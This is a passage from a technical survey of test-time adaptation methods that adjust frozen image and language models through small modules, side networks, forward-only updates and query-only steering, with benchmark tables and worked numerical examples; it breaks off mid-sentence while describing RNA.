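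The table gives the resource use for the same small 40-layer convolutional network, run on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C one after another without a reset. CoTTA updates every weight and keeps extra copies of the model.

| Method | Error | Memory | Time for all 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.7% | 11 MB | 40 s |
| Re-estimated statistics | 41.1% | 11 MB | not given |
| Tent | 38.3% | 188 MB | 2 min 18 s |
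| EATA | 37.1% | 188 MB | 2 min 22 s |
| CoTTA | 38.1% | 409 MB | 22 min 52 s |
| EcoTTA, four parts | 36.4% | 80 MB | 2 min 49 s |

Most of the recovery comes from re-estimating the statistics, which requires no training memory. The modules add about another five points. On ImageNet-C, with a larger network, EcoTTA had a higher error than CoTTA (63.4% versus 62.6%) but used less memory (747 megabytes versus 3,132).

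The rule relies on the frozen parts being a good reference. If a shift is bad enough to make their outputs useless, staying near them does not help.

EcoTTA also needs batches. Its error was 40.0% with 16 images at a time and 99.0% with one. Mixing stored and new statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did, reduced the one-image error to 51.8%, which is better than not adapting but still far above the figure in the table.

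Two years later, *FoCTTA* aimed to remove this dependence. It adds no modules. Before deployment, the developers alter the source images to simulate shifts and select the layers of the main network that get the largest gradients. Only these layers, about 1% of the total, train in use, with the same entropy limit and the same kind of rule as EcoTTA. Hu, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy 4.5 to 14.8 points above earlier methods, including EcoTTA, under equal memory limits. But the updates change the main network itself, so an operator who wants to undo them needs a copy of the original layers.

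### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter changes a frozen weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

z = (W + BA)u.

The matrix A reduces the activations u to r numbers, and B expands these back to full size. If u and z both have 768 numbers, W has 589,824 weights, while A and B together have 6,144 with r = 4. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

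*ViDA* (2023) attaches two small trainable branches to a frozen layer. One compresses the activations to as little as a single number. The other expands them, for example to 128 numbers, before shrinking them again. Together, the branches are meant to follow the current shift while keeping knowledge that is useful across all the shifts the network has met. As data arrive, the method sets two scale factors that control how much each branch contributes to the output.

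If a network's inputs are foggy one day and noisy the next, a single adapter has to unlearn its correction for fog to learn one for noise. According to Zhang, Yin and colleagues, BECoTTA (2024) instead keeps several low-rank modules, called experts, and routes each input among them based on its domain.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, have taken the idea of a collection of adapters further by not training any of them in use. They begin with a bank of low-rank adapters, each trained beforehand on one task for a model that answers questions about images. For a given input the method works as follows:

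1. It picks the few adapters most similar to the task, judging by their weights and by the internal activations they produce on sample inputs.
2. It assigns each a starting share according to that similarity.
3. It searches for better shares by trying random variations and keeping those that make the model less uncertain, with penalties for straying far from the starting mix or for answers that vary between repeated runs.
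4. It uses the new shares only if they beat the starting mix by a set margin and keep the penalties within bounds. Otherwise it falls back on the starting mix.

The model and adapters stay frozen, so a bad update can affect only the few mixing proportions used for one input. With LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, LiST averaged 56.2% on four tasks that no adapter in the bank had trained on, compared with 45.5% for the model alone and 53.4% for MEMO. Most methods that mix the adapters in fixed proportions did slightly worse than the model alone. On eight tasks that had their own adapter, LiST scored 73.5% and the task's own adapter 73.4%, so the search is only worth running on unfamiliar tasks. The acceptance rule relies on uncertainty, so it can't catch a mix that makes the model confidently wrong.

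### Correcting the input instead

All these modules need access to the main network's layers, and many rely on its batch normalisation. In *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026) instead put the auxiliary network in front of the classifier. It corrects the corrupted image, which the frozen classifier then classifies as usual. The same kind of corrector can go in front of any image classifier.

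The corrector has no clean copies of the corrupted images to learn from, so its training compares distributions of features, the inputs to the classifier's last layer. Before deployment, the developers run source images through the classifier and store their features. The corrector then trains until the features of the corrected images have a distribution like that of the stored ones.

To compare the two distributions, Danda and colleagues pick reference points among the stored features. For each point, they average the directions to it from all the other features, weighting every feature equally regardless of distance. If each feature is a single number, each direction is +1 or −1. Suppose the stored values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the reference point is 4. Three of the other values lie below it and one above, so the average, which is the point's position, is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the corruption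 lowers all five values by 2, they all lie below 4 and the position becomes 1. The loss for this point is the squared difference, 0.25, and changing the images so that the values rise again reduces it.

Matching distributions does not ensure that the classes match. Danda and colleagues illustrate this with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. If the corruption rotates the data, two different rotations restore the overall shape, but one of them puts each class where the other belongs. To guard against this, they start the corrector as a network that leaves images unchanged and train it from there. They prove that, under certain conditions, lowering this loss is then equivalent to bringing the corrected data closer to the clean originals. One condition is that the starting point is close to the right solution, so the argument is weakest for severe corruptions. The approach should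 also suffer when the class proportions change, as re-estimated statistics do on a batch of cats, because the two distributions should then differ.

| Test set (highest severity) | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 54.4% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CCT (part transformer) | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-18 | 38.7% | 49.9% |
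| CIFAR-100-C | CCT | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| TinyImageNet-C, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 20.8% | 25.4% |

On ResNet-18 the method did worse than SoTTA, an earlier method for networks with batch normalisation, which reached 82.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 60.5% on CIFAR-100-C. The higher CCT figures are due in large part to CCT being a better classifier to begin with.

The corrector has 6.2 million parameters, more than half as many as the ResNet-18 it serves. Adding it raised peak memory from 765 to 1,429 megabytes and the time for one pass through the data from 1.44 to 2.03 seconds. The distribution comparison needs about 570 megabytes of its own. The corrector trains over repeated passes through a collection of target images with one fixed corruption, so it suits a lasting change, such as a hospital's new scanner, better than changing conditions, such as a car driving into fog.

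### Adapting on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers, the tiny chips in sensors and appliances, may have only 512 kilobytes of working memory, too little to run Tent. Batch normalisation is also a problem, because developers usually merge its layers into neighbouring ones to save space, and a chip that processes one image at a time has no batch.

*TinyTTA* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) splits a network into a few consecutive parts and attaches a small classifier, called an exit, to each. An image goes through the first part, and the first exit makes a prediction. If the prediction's entropy is below a threshold, it becomes the answer and the remaining parts don't run. Otherwise, the image continues to the next part. The exits train in use by lowering the entropy of their predictions. Because only the exits train, the device doesn't store activations for the frozen parts.

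Each exit replaces batch normalisation with weight standardisation, which subtracts the mean of the layer's weights from each weight and divides the result by their standard deviation. It uses no activations, so it works the same for one image as for a hundred. Without it, accuracy dropped by 12 to 15 points.

Jia and colleagues tested this on an STM32H747 chip with a network made for microcontrollers.

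| On the chip, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy | Working memory | Storage | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no updates | 60.2% | 82.8 KB | 290 KB | 55.8 ms | 12.7 mJ |
| TinyTTA | 64.3% | 123 KB | 375 KB | 50.7 ms | 11.5 mJ |

TinyTTA was faster than running without adaptation because easy images left through the early exits, which saved more time than the updates took. The four-point gain is measured against the original network, so it also includes the effect of retraining the model before deployment to add the exits.

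TinyTTA could be compared with other methods on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a cheap single-board computer with a thousand times more memory than the microcontroller. All methods processed one image at a time. TinyTTA took 0.22 seconds per image, EcoTTA 0.37, Tent 0.51 and CoTTA 6.25. EcoTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 13.1%, against 60.2% without adaptation, another sign that it depends heavily on having a batch of images. The tests cover only one type of microcontroller and only image data.

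### Language models that learn from the prompt

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can train on a user's prompt without added labels by predicting each token from the ones before it. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this self-supervised task to adapt a model to specialised subjects such as medicine or agriculture.

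Their signal is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives the actual tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39 = 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity falls to about 2.5.

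The model stays frozen. For each batch of prompts, the method first writes the answers and then updates a low-rank adapter to reduce the perplexity of the prompts, so the update benefits later users. It gives more weight to prompts with high perplexity, whereas EcoTTA skips uncertain images. The difference makes sense because EcoTTA learns from its own predictions, which are unreliable labels when they are uncertain, while the next token of a difficult prompt is still a correct label.

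But the update only improves predictions of the question, and users care about the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues justify the update by adapting a condition that Sun and colleagues used for rotation prediction. The gradients for the question and for the right answer should have a positive inner product. They checked this on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 400 batches of 50 questions with known answers, and the inner product was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches. Each batch result is an average over 50 question-answer pairs, so the check doesn't show that the condition holds for each question. They report improvements of at least 20% over the original models on specialised subjects, whereas minimising entropy could make the models worse.

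Prompts from different users may have nothing in common, and an adapter trained on all of them can also learn from malicious ones. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (Xu, Chen and Yin, 2026) trains a new adapter for each prompt. The adapter starts from zero, is trained on the prompt for up to five steps, is used to generate the answer, and is then discarded.

With so few steps, each one must be large to have any effect, and large steps are dangerous. The following figures are for Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) on a mixed benchmark of specialist, instruction and reasoning tasks. They show the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the correct answer.

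| Steps on the prompt | Same step size for all layers | Learned step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 18% |

Part of the reason for the collapse is arithmetic. The probability of the answer given the prompt is their joint probability divided by the probability of the prompt. If the updates double the probability of the prompt, the answer becomes more likely only if the joint probability more than doubles, and the prompt-only signal does not ensure this.

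The learned step sizes come from a small network called ScaleNet, which takes a summary of the prompt and outputs a multiplier for each layer and each step. The first step was large and later ones were much smaller, and the multipliers for neighbouring layers could differ by orders of magnitude. ScaleNet is trained before deployment on about 30,000 prompts with known answers, so the method is not entirely label-free. Xu and colleagues expect that a ScaleNet trained for one kind of task may not transfer well to very different ones.

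Another measure was how much wording the generated text shared with a reference answer. On news summaries, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.170 to 0.225 after five steps, and on questions about a given passage it rose from 0.772 to 0.831. On general-knowledge questions, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.277 to 0.251. The prompt contains the material for the answer in the first two tasks but not in the third, where training on the question can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

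### Updates without backpropagation

A device can also save the memory that backpropagation uses to store activations by training the modules with forward passes alone. It runs the network with slightly different module weights, measures how the training signal changes, and estimates from this which way to adjust the weights.

Zeroth-order optimisation picks a random direction, moves the weights a little forwards and a little backwards along it, and measures the loss each time. The difference between the two losses, divided by the distance between the two points, gives the slope in that direction. Multiplying the slope by the direction gives a rough gradient.

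In the darkened-images example, the right scale was 2 and the right shift was 3. Suppose the loss is (scale − 2)² + (shift − 3)², and we start from a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The true gradient is then (−2, −6).

1. Along the direction (1, 1), with nudges of 0.1, the loss is 9.22 forwards and 10.82 backwards. The slope is −1.6 / 0.2 = −8, and the estimate is (−8, −8).
2. Along the direction (1, −1), the loss is 10.42 forwards and 9.62 backwards. The slope is 4, and the estimate is (4, −4).
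3. The average of the two estimates is (−2, −6), the true gradient.

This took four forward passes for two parameters. With thousands of parameters, using enough directions takes too much computation, and the estimates become very noisy. Their variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of directions, so keeping modules small matters even more here than with backpropagation.

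Zhang, Yin and colleagues reduce the noise by choosing better directions in which to nudge the weights. They insert one small adapter in the third of a vision transformer's 12 layers. They found that 20 directions accounted for over 96% of the loss's curvature with respect to the adapter's weights, and that these directions changed slowly from one step to the next. Their method, CAZO, keeps a running average of the squared gradient estimates for each weight, and makes smaller nudges where this average is large and bigger ones where the loss is flat.

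FOA, an earlier forward-only method, adds a few extra vectors to the transformer's input, tries 28 random versions of them on each batch, and samples the next versions closer to those that scored best. It doesn't estimate a gradient. ZOA (2025) uses zeroth-order gradient estimates with only two forward passes per image, and stores what it learned on earlier shifts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran all of these methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, resetting the model between corruptions, and measured the computing resources each one used on 50,000 images with the same graphics card.

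| Method | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 93 s | 1,543 MB |
| Tent | 59.8% | 210 s | 6,404 MB |
| CoTTA | 61.9% | 961 s | 17,773 MB |
| EATA | 66.8% | 346 s | 6,696 MB |
| FOA | 65.8% | 2,885 s | 1,553 MB |
| ZOA | 67.5% | 398 s | 1,660 MB |
| Plain zeroth-order, 20 directions | 62.9% | 3,166 s | 1,695 MB |
| CAZO, 2 directions | 65.2% | 417 s | 1,693 MB |
| CAZO, 8 directions | 67.9% | 1,260 s | 1,695 MB |
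| CAZO, 20 directions | 69.0% | 3,127 s | 1,695 MB |

The forward-only methods need barely more memory than running the model, about a quarter of what Tent needs, but they are much slower. CAZO with 20 directions makes 40 forward passes per image and takes 34 times as long as the unadapted model. The better directions are clearly worth using, since they add six points to the plain version with the same amount of compute. But when time matters, ZOA looks like the better choice, because CAZO overtakes it only when given about three times as long.

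The comparison with Tent reflects a difference in signal as well as in how the two methods compute gradients. CAZO's signal combines entropy with a term Tent doesn't use, the distance between the current features' statistics and those of clean source images.

Forward-only updates also work on quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits so they can run on cheap hardware. CAZO raised accuracy from 54.1% to 67.8% with 8-bit weights, and from 47.6% to 61.2% with 6-bit weights.

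### What a small module can't correct

A low-rank adapter can't correct some simple shifts. Suppose the corruption halves all 768 activations entering a layer. To correct this, the adapter would have to add another copy of Wu to the output, so BA would have to equal W. But BA has rank at most four, so it can restore only four combinations of activations unless W also has rank at most four. A normalisation layer corrects the shift exactly with 768 scales, one for each activation. Scales can't undo a corruption that mixes activations with each other, but a low-rank adapter can if the required change to W has rank at most four. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to which shifts a module can correct.

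The position of the module also affects accuracy. An exit at the end of a frozen part, as in TinyTTA, can reweight the features but can't recover details that the frozen layers have lost. Adapting early layers seems to work better. CAZO was most accurate with its adapter in the third layer. EcoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 36.4% with short parts at the start of the network and long parts at the end, and 38.5% with the reverse.

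Making the module bigger soon stops helping. EcoTTA did poorly when it split the network into one or two parts, did best with four or five, and gained nothing more from six to eight. CAZO's best adapter compressed the activations from 768 numbers to 2, and larger adapters were no better and sometimes worse. This suggests that, past a modest size, the training signal limits these methods more than the module's capacity does.

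The newer methods gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2, where Tent had gained nothing. The unadapted vision transformer scored 75.4%, CAZO scored 75.3%, and the best of the nine methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried scored 75.6%. CAZO gained five to six points on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

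## Small networks that run beside a frozen model

Most of the modules described so far sit inside the main network, but an auxiliary network can also run beside it. The small network takes either the same input or the main network's final features and makes its own prediction, which a merging rule combines with the main network's prediction. Only the small network trains, so the device can discard the main network's activations, but each input requires some extra computation.

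Merging can't correct the features the main network extracts from a foggy image, so the small network has to supply information that those features lack.

### Steadier labels on video

*AuxAdapt* (Zhang, Borse and colleagues, 2021) runs a small network beside a frozen model for video segmentation, which gives every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. When a network labels each frame separately, the labels tend to flicker. If road and pavement have nearly equal scores, a tiny change between two frames can flip the label.

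Before deployment, the developers train a large and a small segmentation network separately on the same task. In use, the method does the following for each frame:

1. Both networks compute a score for every class at every pixel, the small one at a lower resolution.
2. The method adds the two sets of scores and gives each pixel the class with the highest total.
3. It treats these classes as correct labels and takes one gradient step on the small network.

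Neighbouring frames look alike, so the step makes the same label more likely in the next frame. Each step also carries over part of the earlier steps, but less when the picture is changing quickly.

To measure consistency, Zhang, Borse and colleagues moved the labels of one frame along the estimated motion to the neighbouring frame and computed how well the two sets of labels overlapped. The accuracy figure is the overlap with the true labels. These are the results on Cityscapes, a set of street videos:

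| Arrangement | Consistency | Accuracy | Computation per frame (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network alone | 72.1 | 81.0 | 750 |
| Small network added, no updates | 73.3 | 80.9 | 768 |
| AuxAdapt | 75.8 | 81.0 | 808 |
| Updating the whole large network instead | 76.2 | 80.9 | 2,249 |

AuxAdapt adds about 8% to the computation, and the updates account for two thirds of the gain in consistency. Updating on only one frame in ten still gave 74.7.

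Zhang, Borse and colleagues also ran the Cityscapes networks on KITTI, driving videos recorded with a different camera setup. AuxAdapt raised consistency from 57.4 to 63.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 65.9 to 65.8. Consistency can rise without accuracy because a pixel with the same wrong label in every frame counts as consistent. Freezing the large network did protect accuracy, since updating all of it lowered accuracy to 62.5.

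Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptify*, applied the idea to gastroscopy videos, to recognise atrophic gastritis, a chronic inflammation of the stomach lining. They add up the small network's outputs over several recent frames and combine the total with the main network's output, using fixed weights. The main network alone classified 82.5% of the validation images correctly. One small network scored 75.8% alone, and merging it with the main network gave up to 85.8%. Another scored 87.8% alone, but merging it gave at most 84.0%, a difference of 15 of the 400 validation images. Results for this second pair ranged from 75.8% to 84.0% across the nine settings tried, so the choice of weights matters a lot, and a hospital without labelled images would have no good way to choose them.

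### Weighting by confidence

In *Small Aid, Big Leap*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the weights vary from image to image. Their method, SAIL, pairs a small network called AdaptNet with CLIP, a frozen vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the classes it is asked to recognise. AdaptNet is an ordinary image classifier trained on labelled source data.

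For each image, SAIL computes a weight λ for the main network from the highest probability in each prediction:

λ = exp(max p_main) / (exp(max p_main) + exp(max p_small)).

The method averages the logarithms of the two networks' probabilities, with weight λ for the main network and 1 − λ for the small one, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the main network predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the small one predicts (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The main network's weight is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.7) = 1.82 / (1.82 + 2.01) ≈ 0.475. For the first class, the weighted average of the logarithms is 0.475 · ln 0.60 + 0.525 · ln 0.20 ≈ −1.09, and e^−1.09 ≈ 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.47 and 0.10 for the other two classes. Dividing all three values by their sum gives (0.37, 0.52, 0.11). The combined prediction is therefore the second class, and if that class is correct,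 the small network has corrected the main network's error.

| Main network | Small network | Weight of main network | Merged answer | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.475 | (0.37, 0.52, 0.11) | second |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | 0.41 | (0.11, 0.85, 0.04) | first |

In the second row, the small network is confidently wrong and overturns a correct answer. Its weight rises only from 0.525 to 0.59, and under this formula neither network's weight can exceed about 0.73. The error comes mostly from averaging logarithms, because a probability close to zero, like the 0.02 here, sharply lowers the merged value.

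The small network also trains on the merged answer, so training can reinforce the mistake. AuxAdapt would do this by training towards (0, 1, 0). SAIL trains towards the merged probabilities, which give the wrong class 0.85 where the small network gave it 0.97, so this part of the training slightly lowers the small network's probability for that class. But SAIL's loss also includes the entropy of the merged answer, and reducing that entropy raises the wrong class's probability again. A third term discourages the network from putting too many images in the same few classes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still spread when CLIP is uncertain or wrong.

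They also tried a plain average and entropy-based weights. The plain average did reasonably well, but the entropy-based weights sometimes did much worse, because the two networks' entropies were on different scales and the entropies of right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily.

In use, SAIL updates the same parameters of AdaptNet as Tent would, the scales and shifts in its normalisation layers, with one step after each batch. When the direction of the updates suddenly departs from the recent trend, it restores some of the deeper normalisation layers to their original values. On ImageNet-C, with all corruptions one after another, accuracy and total running time were as follows:

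| What runs | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 35.9% | 10.1 min |
| Small network alone, unadapted | 39.1% | 4.2 min |
| Small network alone, with Tent | 53.4% | 13.4 min |
| Small network alone, with EATA | 58.7% | 13.3 min |
| SAIL | 59.6% | 17.9 min |

SAIL beat CLIP by almost 24 points on this benchmark, but CLIP did worse than the small network. Adapting the small network alone with EATA came within a point of SAIL and took less time, so using the frozen CLIP model as well added little.

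On CIFAR-10-C the two networks complement each other much better. CLIP scored 74.4% and the small network 57.4%, but merging their answers without updates gave 84.5%, presumably because they made different mistakes. Updates raised this to 86.8%, while the best method that adapted only the small network reached 80.6%. SAIL gained less on shifts in style, such as drawings and clip art, where CLIP was already far more accurate than the small network. On PACS, which mixes photos, cartoons, paintings and sketches, SAIL scored 98.3% and CLIP alone scored 98.2%.

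### New heads on frozen features

Running a second complete network takes a lot of computation, and the network needs its own training. Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, avoid both problems with TAST, which replaces the main network's last layer with 20 small heads that work on its frozen features. The heads start with random weights, so only the main network needs training before deployment.

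TAST keeps a store of feature vectors for each class. At first, each class has one entry, taken from the weights of the original last layer. When a batch arrives, the method works as follows:

1. It adds each image's features to the store under the class that the original classifier predicts, and discards the least confident entries.
2. For each image, it finds the stored entries with the most similar features, up to eight of them.
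3. Each head converts the features to a shorter list, for example 128 numbers instead of 512, and averages the converted entries of each class to get a typical example, called a prototype.
4. The head assigns each neighbour to the class with the closest prototype. If three of four neighbours fall in the cat class and one in the dog class, the image's pseudo-label is 75% cat and 25% dog.
5. The head takes one to three gradient steps to make its prediction for the image match this pseudo-label.

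The final answer is the average of the predictions for the neighbours across all 20 heads. The heads share most of their weights, which reduces the computing resources they need, and the gradient steps do not change the feature extractor.

The heads start out random, so a single one is unreliable. Jang, Chung and Chung tested TAST on four benchmarks in which a classifier trains on images from several styles or locations and then meets a new one. Average accuracy was 64.2% without adaptation, 65.3% with one head and 66.4% with 20 heads. Using the neighbours' labels directly, without any heads, gave 65.8%, so the heads contributed about half a point of the 2.2-point improvement. Tent lowered accuracy to 62.8% on the same benchmarks.

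TAST did poorly on corrupted images. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.6%, compared with 29.1% for the unadapted network and 14.0% for Tent, and it made the network slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. Jang and colleagues built a variant that uses the same kind of pseudo-label but updates the normalisation layers inside the network, and its error on CIFAR-10-C was 13.1%. The pseudo-labels were therefore good enough, and the likely problem is that noise and blur had damaged the frozen features before they reached the heads. TAST may also struggle with many classes and small batches, because it then has too few examples for good prototypes.

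### A side branch trained on several domains

A side network can also process the original image and contribute features that the main network lacks. In *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) attach such a network to CLIP. They train it before deployment on labelled data from several source domains, such as photos from wildlife cameras in different places. Once deployed, the system adapts to a new camera using 16 unlabelled photos, without gradient steps.

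L2C runs a small branch in parallel with CLIP and combines the two networks' features rather than their final answers. On one dataset, a three-layer branch was enough beside a 12-layer CLIP model. L2C multiplies the branch's output by one minus a measure of its similarity to CLIP's features, then adds the result to those features. This reduces the contribution of output that repeats CLIP's features and encourages the branch to supply what they lack.

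To adapt, the branch summarises the 16 photos together in a short list of numbers. The system uses this summary to look up related knowledge in a small memory learned from the source domains, and joins the two into a "domain prompt". For every later image from that camera, a fusion module uses the prompt to adjust the image features and the text features of the classes before the system compares them. The system computes the prompt only once per domain, so the 16 photos add little computation.

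Training imitates this procedure. Each step picks one source domain, computes a prompt from some of its images without their labels, and measures the error on labelled images from the same domain. The branch, the memory and the fusion module train on that error, while CLIP stays frozen.

The results let us separate the effect of training on labelled source data from the effect of adapting to the new domain. All figures are for the smaller of the two CLIP models that Chi and colleagues tested:

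| Test | CLIP alone | Trained branch, no adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals in camera photos (score out of 100 that counts all species equally) | 9.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 14.5% | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| DomainNet: infographics, accuracy | 48.2% | 51.7% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain over CLIP alone comes from the labelled training. Adaptation adds a useful two points on the wildlife photos and almost five on the satellite images. The gain from adaptation also depends on how the branch is trained. When the branch used adaptation but was trained in the ordinary way, on images drawn from all domains at once, it scored 32.8 on the wildlife photos, slightly lower than without adaptation.

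An earlier method that updated a convolutional network scored 38.3 on the wildlife photos. L2C scored lower than that with the smaller CLIP model but reached 48.6 with the larger one. L2C also needs source data from several labelled domains, which a user with only a ready-made classifier doesn't have.

### Models that can only be queried

Companies often sell access to a model without releasing it, so a customer can send an image and get back a prediction but can't see the weights or features. This rules out TAST and L2C, which need the main network's features, and the input corrector of Danda and colleagues, whose training needs gradients through the classifier. SAIL and AuxAdapt would still work if the service returns probabilities or scores for every class.

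The customer also pays for each query, in money and in time. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting in the Dark*, first tried several methods that need only queries. To be able to run many tests, they used a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) of 87 million parameters as if it were a remote service. LAME adjusts the answers for a whole batch so that similar images get similar labels. Zeroth-order methods query the model again with slightly changed inputs. Another option is to average the answers for many altered copies of the image. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, none of these helped much:

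| Method | Queries per image | Time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 45 ms | 55.5% |
| LAME | 1 | 46 ms | 54.1% |
| Zeroth-order | 16 | 450 ms | 55.1% |
| Average over altered copies | 64 | 1,800 ms | 55.6% |
| BETA | 1 | 48 ms | 62.6% |

BETA, the method of Zhang, Niu and colleagues, runs a small public model on the customer's own computer, called the steering model. This was a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. BETA adds a learnable frame, 16 pixels wide, to the edges of every image. The frame has 39,936 adjustable numbers and is the same for all images in a batch. For each batch:

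1. BETA sends the framed images to the remote model, once each, and also runs them through the steering model.
2. It merges the two predictions, with a weight of 0.4 for the steering model and 0.6 for the remote one.
3. It computes the entropy of the merged prediction and its gradient with respect to the frame, going backwards through the steering model only and treating the remote prediction as a fixed list of numbers.
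4. It updates the frame, and separately updates the steering model's normalisation layers to make that model's own predictions more confident.

BETA uses the merged prediction mainly as a training signal. Its final answer can be either the remote model's top class on the framed image or the top class of the merged prediction.

Without the merging, the steering model would be a poor guide. Zhang, Niu and colleagues compared its gradient with the large model's gradient, which they could compute because they were only simulating a remote service. The cosine similarity was about 0.0006, meaning the gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

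The merged entropy breaks down into three parts:

H(merged) = 0.4 · H(steering) + 0.6 · H(remote) + D.

D measures how much the two predictions disagree and is zero when they are identical. The earlier predictions, (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) from the steering model and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) from the remote one, merge into (0.44, 0.46, 0.10). The merged prediction has an entropy of 0.95, of which 0.86 comes from the two models' own uncertainty and 0.09 from their disagreement.

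The effect on the gradient is more important. If we move a little probability in the steering model's prediction from the first class to the second, its own entropy falls at a rate of ln(0.70 / 0.20) = 1.25, so minimising that alone pushes the model strongly towards the second class. The merged entropy falls at a rate of only 0.4 · ln(0.46 / 0.44) ≈ 0.02. Minimising the merged entropy therefore barely changes the steering model when the two models disagree like this, and sharpens their shared answer when they agree.

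The protection fails if the steering model predicts (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) instead, because the merged prediction is then (0.37, 0.57, 0.06) and the update pushes towards the wrong class. An overconfident mistake by the remote model has the same effect, and Zhang, Niu and colleagues do not expect any method that uses one query per image to recover from it.

Merging alone did not keep the frame stable either, and accuracy fell to 51.6%, below that of the unadapted model. BETA therefore skips images on which the steering model is very uncertain, and penalises the frame for changing that model's predictions. Skipping uncertain images alone gave 60.2%, the penalty alone gave 59.7%, and both together gave the 62.6% in the table.

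A frame tuned with a small model also helps a different, larger one, which is a little surprising. Zhang, Niu and colleagues suggest that a change that makes an image easier for one network tends to make it easier for others trained on similar pictures. This is only an intuition, but they ruled out the simpler explanation that BETA gains just by averaging two models' answers. Adapting the steering model separately and averaging its answers with the remote model's gave 57.1%.

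The comparison in the table makes BETA look somewhat better than it is. The steering model had an accuracy of 39.5%, but SAR, an existing adaptation method, raised it to 57.4%, so a customer with a graphics card could beat the unadapted ViT-B/16 without paying for any queries. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues used a larger model (ViT-L/16) as the remote service, its unadapted accuracy was 61.1%, higher than SAR achieved on the steering model, and BETA raised it to 65.1%.

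BETA was also tested on Clarifai, a commercial service that charges $0.0032 per request. With a budget of $5 for each of the 15 corruptions, enough for about 1,560 images, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%. On low-contrast images, BETA gained 5.2 points for $0.40, while a zeroth-order method needed more than $100 for a similar gain. The customer also has to supply about 2.6 gigabytes of graphics memory for the steering model. Using a steering model with 6 million parameters halved memory use but reduced the gain on ImageNet-C from 7.1 points to 2.7.

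For specialised tasks there may be no suitable steering model to download. Zhang, Niu and colleagues then build one from a small public CLIP model, using only the names of the classes. They tested this on Derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions in seven classes:

| Method | Accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the remote model | Accuracy with BiomedCLIP as the remote model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.9% | 60.9% |
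| LAME | 56.0% | 60.4% |
| Average over altered copies | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| BETA | 58.6% | 62.1% |

On the skin lesions, BETA improved CLIP ViT-B/16 by 2.7 points, compared with 0.1 for LAME. On satellite images, the same method gave a gain of 11.3 points. Zhang, Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to the class names, because when CLIP's text features represent specialised medical terms badly, the steering model's predictions are close to uniform and its gradients carry little information. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on scientific images, was more accurate on the skin lesions without adaptation than CLIP was with BETA.

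## Controllers trained beforehand to adjust a frozen network

Most of the methods so far take gradient steps at test time. Each step takes time, depends on a well-chosen step size and can make the network worse. But the steps that help with one blurred photo probably resemble those that help with the next, so developers can train a second network, called the controller, in advance to predict the result of the steps without taking them. Researchers call this amortised optimisation because the computation for one long training run is spread over many quick predictions.

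Yeo and colleagues trained controllers for depth estimation, segmentation and image classification. In their method, Rapid Network Adaptation (RNA), the controller has 5% to 20% as many parameters as the main network, depending on the task.

### How RNA adjusts a layer

For each input or batch, RNA works as follows:

1. The frozen main network makes its ordinary prediction.
2. The system computes an adaptation signal, such as the depth of a few points from structure from motion.
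3. The controller takes the prediction and the signal, and outputs a scale γ and an offset β for each of several layers.
4. The main network runs again on the same input with these adjustments in place, and the second prediction is the answer.

The adjustment to a layer's activations u is

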